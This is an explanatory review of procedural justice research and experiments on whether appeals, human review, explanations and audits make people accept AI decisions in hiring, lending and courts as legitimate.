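# When People Accept AI Oversight Procedures as Legitimate

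## Legitimacy and procedural justice

Employers, banks, welfare offices and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or bail. Laws and internal policies require oversight procedures for many of these systems, including explanations of decisions, appeals, human review, hearings with two opposing sides, and outside audits. People usually justify these procedures as ways to catch mistakes. Since the 1970s, psychologists who study courts, police forces and workplaces have argued that procedures also make people more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them. These psychologists call their subject procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made as distinct from the fairness of its result.

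Suppose a company uses software to score job applications and rejects one applicant because her score is below the cut-off. With an explanation, she would learn what lowered her score, such as a two-year gap in her employment record, but the rejection would stand. With an appeal, she could respond that she spent those years caring for a parent, or that the software misread a date, and someone would have to reconsider the decision. A human reviewer would read her file and could overrule the software, though she might never learn that a person had been involved. In an adversarial review, one side would argue for the rejection and another against it before a third party who decides. An independent audit probably wouldn't affect her own application, because an outside body would run thousands of files through the software to check for patterns, such as lower scores for women who have taken leave.

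So the appeal, the human reviewer and the adversarial review can change her result, while the explanation and the audit cannot by themselves. Whether any of them would make her more willing to accept the rejection is a separate question that depends partly on what acceptance means.

### What legitimacy means

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among the people affected that a decision or an authority is proper and that they should accept it, whatever its actual merits. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gives a definition common in management research, that legitimate actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate within some socially constructed system of norms". The paper distinguishes three grounds for that judgement: the audience's self-interest, its moral approval, and its being so used to an arrangement that nobody questions it. A job applicant who is hired may consider the scoring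 software legitimate out of self-interest alone. Procedural justice research mostly studies moral approval among people whose self-interest gives them reason to reject the decision.

The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) shaped much of the field, used a narrower idea. Martin and Waldman (2022) note in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that Tyler treats legitimacy as a felt obligation to comply with an authority's directives, whatever one stands to gain. This fits police officers and judges, who give orders, better than it fits the company that rejected the applicant. She can complain, sue, or tell her friends not to apply, but the company has given her no order to disobey. Suchman's wider notion is more useful for such private decisions. Even police researchers have no settled definition. The review *Police legitimacy and procedural justice for children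 and youth* collects definitions that range from recognising an authority's right to govern one's behaviour to believing that social arrangements are "appropriate, proper, and just". The choice of definition affects measurement. One analysis in the bulletin *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2015) found that a felt duty to obey and moral endorsement both predicted compliance with the law, so a survey that covers only duty misses part of what makes people comply.

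Normative legitimacy is whether a decision deserves acceptance by moral or legal standards, regardless of opinion. People may accept a decision that doesn't deserve it or reject one that does. A company could win over applicants with a courteous letter while its software discriminates against them, and people could distrust a careful, well-tested system. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, draws a related distinction between actions that people perceive as matching their norms and actions that do match them. Normative legitimacy requires more than a match, because the norms of the people affected may be poor. Martin and Waldman state that they measure only perceptions and do not defend the use of algorithms to make decisions about people.

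Trust and fairness are related to legitimacy, and researchers often use them as proxies for it. Trust is an expectation about how someone will behave, while fairness is a judgement about how someone has treated a person or divided something up. A job applicant rejected by hiring software might think the decision unfair but still accept that the company was entitled to choose. Or she might trust the software to predict job performance but deny that anyone should hire people that way. Hoeppner and Samek (2024), in *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write that people will accept an algorithmic decision as legitimate only if they perceive it as fair. This causal claim may be right, but an experiment that measures only fairness cannot confirm it.

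### Control, rules and standing

Modern research on procedural justice starts with *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. In a 1977 review, Diamond and Zeisel identify the book's central concern as the distribution of control between the decision-maker and the disputants. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and decision control is control over the result. In *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976), Thibaut, Walker and two colleagues expected people to prefer procedures that leave the evidence to the disputants and the decision to a third party. They laid out twelve procedures, ranging from full control by the decision-maker to full control by the disputants, which included autocratic decision, arbitration, adversary hearing, mediation and bargaining.

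The applicant has very little control over either the process or the decision. She chose what to put in her application, but the company's software determines which parts of it count. An appeal would give her back some control over the process but none over the decision. LaTour and colleagues also report that, in earlier experiments, third parties cared more than disputants about controlling the decision and less about controlling how evidence was presented. A company that designs its own review process is in the third party's position, so it may well undervalue the control over evidence that its applicants want.

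Thibaut and Walker thought people want process control for a practical reason. According to the handbook chapter *Organizational Justice*, they held that disputants voice their concerns to influence the outcome. Their 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*, added that the right procedure depends on the aim of the dispute. As Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains, they argued that the decision-maker should run the inquiry when the aim is to establish the truth, but that the parties should control the evidence when the aim is to divide something justly between parties with opposed interests. Thibaut and Walker put all legal cases in the second group, but Sevier's experiments suggest that the public does not. People saw a whodunit murder case as mainly a question of truth, and saw cases that compare someone's conduct with that of a reasonable person as mainly a question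 of justice. They were also more willing to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure matched the aim of the dispute. Under this scheme, hiring has both aims, because whether an applicant can do the job is a question of fact, while choosing among forty capable applicants is a question of just division.

Gerald Leventhal, a psychologist who studied how organisations allocate resources, widened the list of things that make a procedure fair. In 1980 he proposed six rules:

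- Consistency: the same treatment for everyone, and from one occasion to the next.
- Bias suppression: no prejudice and, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, put it, no self-interest on the decision-maker's part.
- Accuracy: good information as the basis of the decision.
- Correctability: some way to reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: attention to the concerns of the groups that the decision affects.
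- Ethicality: no methods that people find wrong in themselves, such as deception or spying.

Software can be consistent without anyone making an effort, but it doesn't make decisions correctable unless an organisation builds an appeal process around it. Two of the six criteria, accuracy and correctability, are explicitly about getting the answer right, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that procedural fairness is wholly separate from good decisions.

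Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind proposed a group-value model of procedural justice in 1988 and extended it into a relational model of authority in 1992. On their account, people care about their place in the groups they belong to and take an authority's treatment of them as evidence of that place. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) write that people use their judgements of procedural justice to gauge the quality of their relationship with authorities and with the groups behind them. According to Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000), in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, people look for neutrality, trustworthiness and respect for their rights. Later research on policing usually adds a fourth element, voice, which is the chance to state one's case.

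Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that authorities benefit when people judge them by treatment rather than results, because an authority can seldom give every party what it wants but can treat every party with respect. Under their model, however, treatment should matter most where people feel a personal connection with the authority, and they had judges, teachers and supervisors in mind. A rejected applicant whose only contact is an automated email has no such connection with the software, and perhaps little with the company.

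### Two accounts of why procedure matters

People may value a procedure because it catches or reverses mistakes (the error-correction account) or because it shows that they are respected and have standing, whatever it corrects (the relational account). In ordinary cases, both accounts imply that an appeal should raise acceptance if it has a real chance of overturning an error and is run by someone who listens.

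The error-correction and relational accounts predict different reactions to a procedure that corrects nothing. Suppose a job applicant learns that a company's appeals don't change its error rate, but that a recruiter will hear her out properly. The hearing should make her more willing to accept the result if people want standing, as the relational account holds, but not if they want error correction. The predictions also differ if the company halves its error rate and tells everyone so, but gives nobody a chance to speak. Acceptance should then rise on the error-correction account and hardly change on the relational one.

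Everyday procedures rarely separate accuracy from respect. A neutral decision-maker treats people as equals and also makes fewer mistakes. Explanations based on accuracy or respect also leave out the wish to win. LaTour and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whom the evidence disadvantaged preferred procedures that limited the third party's control, while people whom it favoured were more willing to let the third party take charge. Someone with a weak case who wants control over the evidence is not seeking accuracy, and may not be seeking respect either.

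Much of the early support for the relational model comes from comparing the effects of good treatment with those of a favourable outcome, meaning that people got what they wanted, without considering accuracy. In one of their four studies, Tyler and colleagues asked about 300 employees in the United States about a recent dispute involving their supervisor. They estimated how strongly good treatment and a favourable outcome each predicted willingness to accept the supervisor's decision, on a scale where zero means no link. Among employees who preferred bosses who consult, treatment had a weight of 0.71 and outcome 0.22. Among those who preferred bosses who simply decide, treatment had a weight of 0.31 and outcome 0.59. The relational model predicted this pattern, which also means that the effect of respectful treatment varies between people. Because a favourable outcome is not necessarily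 a correct one, these figures do not help settle the dispute between the relational model and the error-correction account.

### How researchers measure fairness

Organisational psychologists usually divide fairness into four parts and measure them with questionnaires. Jason Colquitt published the best-known one in 2001. Its distributive items cover whether a result reflects the effort a person put in. The procedural items cover whether people could express their views and appeal, and whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased and based on accurate information. Interpersonal items cover politeness and dignity, and informational items cover whether the decision-maker was candid and gave thorough explanations.

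The procedural items combine voice, accuracy and appeal into one score. If an oversight procedure raises that score, the increase is equally consistent with both accounts. Researchers can learn more only by examining the items separately or by using a design that holds accuracy fixed.

Applying the scales to algorithms has further changed what they measure. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies, 23 of them conducted in the United States, with more than 25,000 observations in total. In this literature, informational fairness means that the system provides explanations, which is close to the original meaning. Interpersonal fairness, which originally concerned politeness, now means respecting privacy and not using protected data. Some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" only for the choice of input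 variables, such as whether a model may consider race. Two papers that both report a gain in procedural fairness may therefore have measured quite different things.

Who fills in the questionnaire also matters. *Riding the fifth wave*, an article on organisational justice, separates the reactions of actors, recipients and observers. Thibaut and Walker had already found that recipients and observers react differently. In Diamond and Zeisel's account of one experiment, participants were more satisfied when there was a second attorney, when an attorney was aligned with the client and when the client had chosen the attorney. Observers responded only to the second attorney. They seem to have noticed the procedure's visible structure and given little thought to whose side anyone was on. Survey experiments that describe a hiring algorithm to members of the public put them in the observer's position,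 so their ratings may be a poor guide to how a decision subject, the person the decision is about, would feel about the same appeal.

### From fair treatment to compliance

Governments took an interest in this research because of its argument that fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate, and that people who see it as legitimate obey it. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote *Why People Obey the Law* for the premise that citizens who find the authorities legitimate are less likely to break laws because "they believe that they ought to follow them, regardless of potential for punishment". Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) held that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as well as the fear of punishment does.

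Most of the support for procedural justice theory comes from surveys in which the same people rate how the police treat them, how legitimate they find the police, and how far they obey the law. These ratings are reliably correlated, but the reason is less clear. People who already respect the police may remember a traffic stop more kindly, or a trusting upbringing may influence all the answers. Tyler and colleagues themselves concede that similar wording could inflate the link, since "the authority treated me honestly" and "the authority was ethical" are nearly the same question. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* took the order of events into account and concluded that it remained unclear whether police fairness helps foster legitimacy, at least among young offenders.

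Nagin and Telep made this criticism in 2017 and repeated it in 2020 with newer studies. They found no good evidence that policies which improve treatment raise legitimacy and thereby compliance. They also insist that their objection goes deeper than a shortage of randomised trials. People form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, and one polite encounter has little influence by comparison. The content of the rules matters as well. In an experiment with 272 people who had criminal records, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found that the police lost legitimacy when participants morally agreed with the act being punished. A considerate appeal may likewise do little to win over an applicant who thinks it wrong to penalise career gaps at all. Nagin and Telep still think fair treatment has social value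 in its own right, whatever its effect on crime.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) have since tested the chain directly in a large field trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. It involved 28 officers on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Half the officers took a 40-hour course in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Researchers rode along on 129 shifts without knowing who had taken it, and saw the trained officers behave clearly more fairly and less disrespectfully. Those officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests than the others, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower, though calls from the public did not reliably fall. Residents of these streets also became less likely than those of the comparison streets to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

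Yet residents' ratings of procedural justice and of police legitimacy barely changed. Weisburd and colleagues say this does not support the theory that fair behaviour by police increases their legitimacy. The result does not clearly refute the theory either, because in Tucson and Cambridge the trained officers accounted for only about half of the police time on their streets, and untrained colleagues answered emergency calls in between. The survey also sampled households, so many respondents may have judged the police without ever having dealt with a trained officer.

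Studies of people who did deal with the police are more favourable. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a meta-analysis of 28 studies of police training that included at least one procedural justice principle. People who had contact with the police in the training condition had about one and a half times the odds of reporting fair treatment, and compliance and satisfaction also improved. The estimated gain in legitimacy was similar (odds ratio 1.58), but it was based on only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant, so the training may have a worthwhile effect on legitimacy or none.

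## Separating the value of a procedure from the value of accuracy

Suppose a survey shows that job applicants think better of hiring software when they can appeal its decisions. They may like being heard, or they may assume that a company with an appeals process makes fewer mistakes, in which case they value the appeal only as a sign of accuracy. Most studies can't distinguish these two explanations because of how they handle accuracy.

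Some studies don't say how often the software is wrong. Respondents then have to guess, and the procedure can change their guess, since a company that invites appeals looks like it has little to hide. Other studies state the same error rate in every version of the scenario. This removes some of the guesswork, but the procedure can still correct mistakes. If the software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants in every version, an appeal could reverse some of those rejections, and acceptance may rise only for that reason.

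Researchers can separate the error-correction account from the relational one by removing a procedure's power to correct errors, or by varying the number of errors and seeing whether the procedure's value changes. A weaker option is to ask people how accurate they think the decision-maker is and estimate how much of their reaction depends on that belief.

### Speaking after the decision

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, a 1990 paper by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, describes an experiment in which participants worked towards a target set by an experimenter. Some gave their views before the experimenter chose the target, some could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who never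 spoke did.

Comments on a settled decision cannot correct it, so error correction does not readily explain the benefit of speaking late. Lind, Kanfer and Earley also measured how much control participants felt they had, and found that this feeling explained only part of the benefit of voice. The extra benefit of speaking early may come from having influence, but it may also come from being respected, because an experimenter who asks for opinions before deciding shows more respect than one who asks afterwards.

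The experiment shows that voice can have value even without influence over the decision. But a target in a laboratory task is very different from a rejected job application, so the experiment gives little idea of how much of an appeal's value comes from voice alone when software has made a decision that may be wrong.

### What error correction predicts

If the software wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants and appeals reverse half of those rejections, appeals save 5 applicants. At the same reversal rate, appeals save 10 applicants if the software wrongly rejects 20, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. In general, if the software wrongly rejects a share *e* of qualified applicants and appeals reverse a share *r* of those rejections, appeals save a share *r* × *e* of all qualified applicants.

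An applicant who values the appeal only for the mistakes it reverses should therefore value it about three times as much when the error rate is 30 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. If she values it only as a way of being treated with respect, the error rate should make no difference. If she values it for both reasons, only part of its value should grow with the error rate, and the size of the increase would show how much she values having mistakes corrected.

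Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) test this prediction in an experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They consider the appeal the sharpest test, because a rejected applicant can use it to get the decision reversed. The prediction applies less clearly to other procedures. A bias audit may change how mistakes are distributed across groups without reducing their number, and asking for a human evaluator from the start helps only if the human makes fewer mistakes than the software.

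### An experiment with job seekers

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 people in the United States who were looking for work, three quarters of whom said that an AI system had evaluated them before. They used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. Six features varied independently:

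- Who decides: the AI alone, a person who chooses among the applicants the AI has let through, or a person who receives the AI's suggestions.
- The error rate: the system wrongly rejects about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.
- Explanation: a meaningful explanation of the decision, or none.
- Opt-out: whether applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- Appeal: whether a person will review the application again after a rejection.
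- Audit: whether an independent body checks the system for bias.

In one pair, the AI decided alone in System A and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of qualified applicants. In System B, a person decided after suggestions from the AI, and applicants got an explanation, but the error rate was 30 per cent. A respondent who picks B accepts much lower accuracy in return for a human decision and an explanation. The researchers collected more than 15,000 such choices and varied the features independently, so they could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that respondents would choose a system.

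Offering an appeal raised the probability that respondents chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, from 42.3 to 57.9 per cent. An opt-out raised it by 12.9 points, an explanation by 12.8 and an audit by 6.8. Human involvement had a much larger effect. Compared with an AI that decided alone, a human decision after AI suggestions added 28.7 points, and a human decision after AI screening added 25.7. Cutting the rate of wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent added 28.5 points, so respondents valued it about as much as putting a person in charge.

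These averages cover people who may want different things, so a positive average does not mean that most respondents prefer the feature. The results held when Wang and colleagues used respondents' ratings of each system's acceptability instead of their choices, and when they excluded people who rushed or answered carelessly.

### Whether the value rose with the error rate

The effects so far fit either account, since a 10 per cent error rate leaves many errors to correct. Telling the accounts apart depends on how each effect changed as errors became more common. In an ordinary significance test, a non-significant result could mean either that there was no change or that the data were too noisy to show one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change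 of up to 0.05 in either direction was too small to matter. A feature passed if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its change lay inside those limits.

| Feature | Average effect on choice | Change in effect from 10% to 30% error | 90% confidence interval for the change | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
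| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement (both forms) | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The limit of 0.05 is a judgement, and it is a looser test for some features than for others. With a limit of 0.03, the appeal and the opt-out would still have passed, but the explanation and the audit would narrowly have failed. The audit's effect was only 0.066 at the lowest error rate, and the data are consistent with a rise of 0.032, which would be an increase of nearly half. The result therefore doesn't establish that the audit's value was unrelated to the number of errors.

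Correcting mistakes could account for much less of the appeal's value than of the audit's. The appeal's effect was 0.150 at a 10 per cent error rate. If all of that came from correcting mistakes, it should have roughly tripled at 30 per cent, but it hardly changed. Suppose instead that only part of the effect is corrective and that this part grows in proportion to the error rate. The largest rise inside the confidence interval, 0.022, would then put the corrective part at no more than about 7 per cent of the appeal's effect at the lowest error rate. The same calculation for the audit gives at most about a quarter.

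Human involvement failed the test because its effect fell as errors became more common, whereas error correction predicts a rise. Its advantage over an AI deciding alone was 0.285 at a 10 per cent error rate, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people value human decision-makers less when errors are common, and they are probably right. Respondents chose systems with a 30 per cent error rate only 36 per cent of the time, which leaves less room for any other feature to make a difference. In a logit model, a standard way of allowing for this limit, the fall was no longer statistically significant. The same limit could also have hidden a rise in the value of the appeal, but the logit estimate of that change was close to zero too.

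Another comparison also counts against error correction as the explanation. A person who receives the AI's suggestions can see every application, including those the AI would reject, while a person who decides only after the AI has screened applicants never sees the ones it rejected. If respondents valued error correction, their preference for the first arrangement should grow as wrongful rejections become more common. They did prefer it, by 0.030, but the margin stayed about the same at every error rate. Wang and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the test of the appeal.

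### Other reasons for a flat result

People who care only about errors could still value an appeal equally at every error rate if they trusted it less when the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility because they told respondents that a re-review was available but not how well it worked. Someone who thinks appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections would expect them to reverse 5 per 100 applicants at a 10 per cent error rate. To expect the same 5 at a 30 per cent error rate, she would have to think appeals reverse only one wrongful rejection in six. That is a steep loss of confidence, but it isn't absurd, since a company that rejects 30 per cent of its good candidates may well run a bad appeals process.

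The size of the appeal's effect makes this explanation less convincing. Each percentage point of error was worth about 0.014, so removing every mistake from a system with a 10 per cent error rate should be worth roughly 0.14. Respondents valued the appeal at 0.150 in such systems. Error correction alone would explain that only if they believed appeals reverse practically every wrongful rejection. This calculation is rough, because nobody in the experiment saw a system without errors, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

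Wang and colleagues also suggest that applicants may take the appeal as a sign that the company's software is better than the stated error rate implies. This could explain why the appeal's value stayed flat only if respondents inferred about the same number of avoided mistakes from it whether the screen showed an error rate of 10 per cent or 30 per cent. The experiment did not measure what respondents believed about this, so it cannot rule out the explanation.

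Wanting to win the job would also lead people to value an appeal equally at every error rate. The error rate covered only qualified people whom the system wrongly rejected, but many applicants are rejected because someone else was better, and an appeal gives them another chance at the job whatever the error rate.

People may also want some control for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point to an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. The result fits a flat value for the appeal and the opt-out, which both give the applicant something to do. It fits a flat value for the audit less well, because the applicant has no part in the audit.

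The experiment is good evidence against the simple view that people value an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it corrects. It is much weaker evidence for the relational account because, as Wang and colleagues say, concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they found.

Choosing a system is also different from finding it legitimate. Respondents in the experiment chose between two imaginary systems and could not refuse both. They had not just lost a job, and the appeal took none of their time or effort. Wang and colleagues asked separately whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, while the average intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. About 8 per cent of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to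 apply anyway. The strength of respondents' preference for human involvement was only weakly related to either measure. An employer could therefore offer the features that applicants choose in a survey and still not persuade them that it has the right to use AI on them.

### Human judges and robot judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the legal scholars Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured beliefs about accuracy instead of varying accuracy itself. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The stories varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed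 his words, and the algorithm evaluated his credibility and emotions.

Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human, a difference that Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points, and the gains were again just under 0.3 points each. They found no reliable sign that either gain was smaller for the algorithm than for the human.

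Two gains of about 0.29 points add up to 0.58, the size of the gap. Accordingly, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that held a hearing and gave clear reasoning and a human judge who did neither. They call this algorithmic offsetting. A human judge who did both would be ahead again. Chen and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds, because many human decisions involve no hearing and are hard to follow, and software might provide hearings and clear reasoning more cheaply. But they did not run an equivalence test, so the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence of equal fairness than it may sound.

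Chen and colleagues then tried to explain the gap with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through an intermediate factor. For instance, people might rate an algorithm as less fair because they think it is less accurate. If that were the whole explanation, people who gave the same accuracy estimate would rate the human and the algorithm as equally fair. The researchers asked respondents how often the decision-maker was right, whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, understanding for 12.0 per cent and voice for only 2.0 per cent.

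These percentages are weaker support for the error-correction account than they first appear, because Chen and colleagues randomised only who decided, not what respondents believed. To interpret the percentages causally, they had to assume that, after accounting for the type of decision-maker and the respondent's trust in legal authorities, nothing else affected both the respondent's beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness rating. They call this assumption strong and say that nobody can verify it with data. Someone who dislikes computers, for example, might rate an algorithm low on both fairness and accuracy. Respondents also rated fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy and voice, so some may have chosen an accuracy figure to match their fairness rating.

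The low figure for voice is particularly easy to misread because it concerns only the difference in perceived fairness between a human and an algorithm. In the experiment, John was as likely to get a hearing from one as from the other. If respondents thought he had about as much opportunity to speak in both cases, voice could not explain much of the gap, however much they valued it. A hearing still raised fairness ratings by almost 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues did not estimate how much of that gain came from a belief that hearings make decisions more accurate, so the gain is compatible with both accounts.

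In the story about bail, respondents also read that either decision-maker could predict the risks "to a very high degree of accuracy". The mediation result suggests that they still thought the algorithm less accurate. Describing two decision-makers' accuracy in the same words evidently doesn't make people believe they are equally accurate, which is a problem for every study that tries to control for accuracy this way.

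### Do the two experiments conflict?

Chen and colleagues find that beliefs about accuracy matter a great deal in explaining why people prefer human decision-makers to algorithms. Wang and colleagues, who mainly tested what an appeal, an opt-out or an audit adds to a system, find that the value of an appeal does not depend on the error rate. Both findings can be true, because a person could prefer human judges because she thinks they make fewer mistakes and also want a right of appeal whatever the error rate.

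Both experiments tested human involvement, and their results on it are compatible. Wang and colleagues gave respondents an error rate for each system, so by the stated figures a person's involvement did not make a system more accurate. Respondents still gave it great weight, though some may have doubted the figures and supposed that a person would do better. Chen and colleagues estimated that accuracy explains just under 30 per cent of the gap. Even if that estimate is right, other reasons could explain much of the gap.

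The job seekers were also choosing a system that might one day judge them, while Chen and colleagues' respondents were rating how a court had treated someone else. It would connect the two findings to vary the stated error rates of the judge and the algorithm in one experiment and ask people how much a hearing was worth. For now, the claim that the value of an appeal doesn't depend on the error rate rests mainly on Wang and colleagues' experiment, which is only a few months old and used one online sample from one country.

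### Stated accuracy and outside observers

Other researchers have varied accuracy in studies of outside observers. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 American adults. Respondents compared decision-makers who chose either which defendants to release before trial or which bank loans to approve. For each decision-maker, respondents saw three randomly chosen figures: the rate of crime or loan default resulting from its decisions, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority people whom it wrongly jailed or refused.

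When respondents had to choose between a human and an algorithm, they chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pre-trial release and 4.3 points for loans. In the pre-trial case, the algorithm would have needed a crime rate 8 percentage points lower than the human's to be chosen as often. Respondents also rated the human's performance as better, although the figures for both came from the same ranges and were identical on average.

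This preference was strongly related to what people believed about humans and algorithms. In the pre-trial case, about 40 per cent of respondents thought that human judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down in the real world, and they chose the human 63 per cent of the time. Another 33 per cent thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. Bansak and Paulson did not plan this analysis in advance and asked about beliefs after the choices, so it cannot show that the beliefs came first. Still, it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that part of the preference for human decision-makers reflects an opinion about how well they do the job.

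The preference for humans was also much smaller than among Wang and colleagues' job seekers. People may care more about who decides when the decision is about them. But the experiments also differed in the kind of decision and in the human option. Wang and colleagues offered a person working with an AI, while the other experiment offered a judge or bank manager with no algorithm. Wang and colleagues also had no group of observers, so their experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from being the person judged.

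*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test for explanations. In one of its seven studies, 261 Americans rated how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, for systems that were 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent accurate in uses such as hiring and allocating vaccines. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy. It fell slightly as accuracy rose, as would be expected if people value explanations for helping to correct errors, since a more accurate system makes fewer of them. However, each person rated all four levels for each use, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions. Wang and colleagues' estimate for explanations was also small and in the same direction.

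On average, however, people leaned towards accuracy when Nussberger and colleagues made them choose between it and explainability. In two further studies, one with 112 people and one with 1,344, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not accurate at all. They leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the AI was rationing something scarce, the same conditions that had led people to rate explanations as more important in an earlier study. The slider's endpoints may have biased the results towards accuracy, because few people want a system that is never right, and the researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have had a similar effect.

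Longer deliberation produced a more mixed result. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in the other two scenarios they valued explainability at least as much. Thirty-six people are too few to represent the public, but their votes suggest the slider result may not hold for every kind of decision.

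None of this contradicts Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which the value of an appeal did not vary with the error rate. Someone can value a procedure equally at every error rate and still give it up for a large enough gain in accuracy. In the experiment, cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent had nearly twice the effect of adding an appeal, which implies that a gain of that size would outweigh the loss of an appeal.

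## Explanations of decisions

The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an explanation about as much as the right to ask for a human evaluation. But none of them read an actual explanation, so each could imagine one that would satisfy them. A real explanation may be vague, reveal something the applicant objects to, or tell her how to succeed next time, and people react differently to each.

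"Transparency" can mean notice, publication or reasons. Notice means telling people that a machine took part in a decision. Publication means describing how a system works in general, such as what data it uses and what it is meant to predict. Giving reasons means telling a person why the decision about them came out as it did. A bank can provide any of these without the others. For example, it could publish its whole scoring formula and still leave a rejected applicant unable to work out which of forty inputs caused the rejection.

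### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's software refuses a man who asked to borrow £5,000. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, sorted the technical and legal proposals for explaining such a decision into four styles. In his case, they might look like this:

- Weight of each factor: his existing debts counted 7 points against him, a missed payment 4 and his postcode 3, while his income counted 5 in his favour.
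- Counterfactual: the bank would have approved the loan if he had earned £2,000 more a year, or had asked for £4,000.
- Similar case: an earlier customer with nearly the same income and debts borrowed £5,000 and failed to repay it.
- Group statistics: the bank approves 40 per cent of applicants of his age and occupation.

A man who is refused a loan could be given four kinds of explanation, all of them true: the weights of the factors, a counterfactual, a similar case, or group statistics. The weights show which factors counted, but not how much he would have to change. A counterfactual shows him a way to get the loan, but if a higher income would have been enough, it leaves out his postcode, even though that counted too. The similar case doesn't show which resemblance mattered, and the group statistics contain almost nothing about him. Many of the tools that generate explanations also only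 approximate how a model behaves around one case, so an explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

Binns and colleagues tested all four styles in three experiments. In the first, 19 people in a British city read fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and thought aloud as they judged them. Every case ended badly for the person involved. Participants engaged closely with the explanations. One approved of a loan refusal because the counterfactual explanation gave the applicant alternatives. Another objected to any judgement based on statistics as "simply reducing a human being to a percentage".

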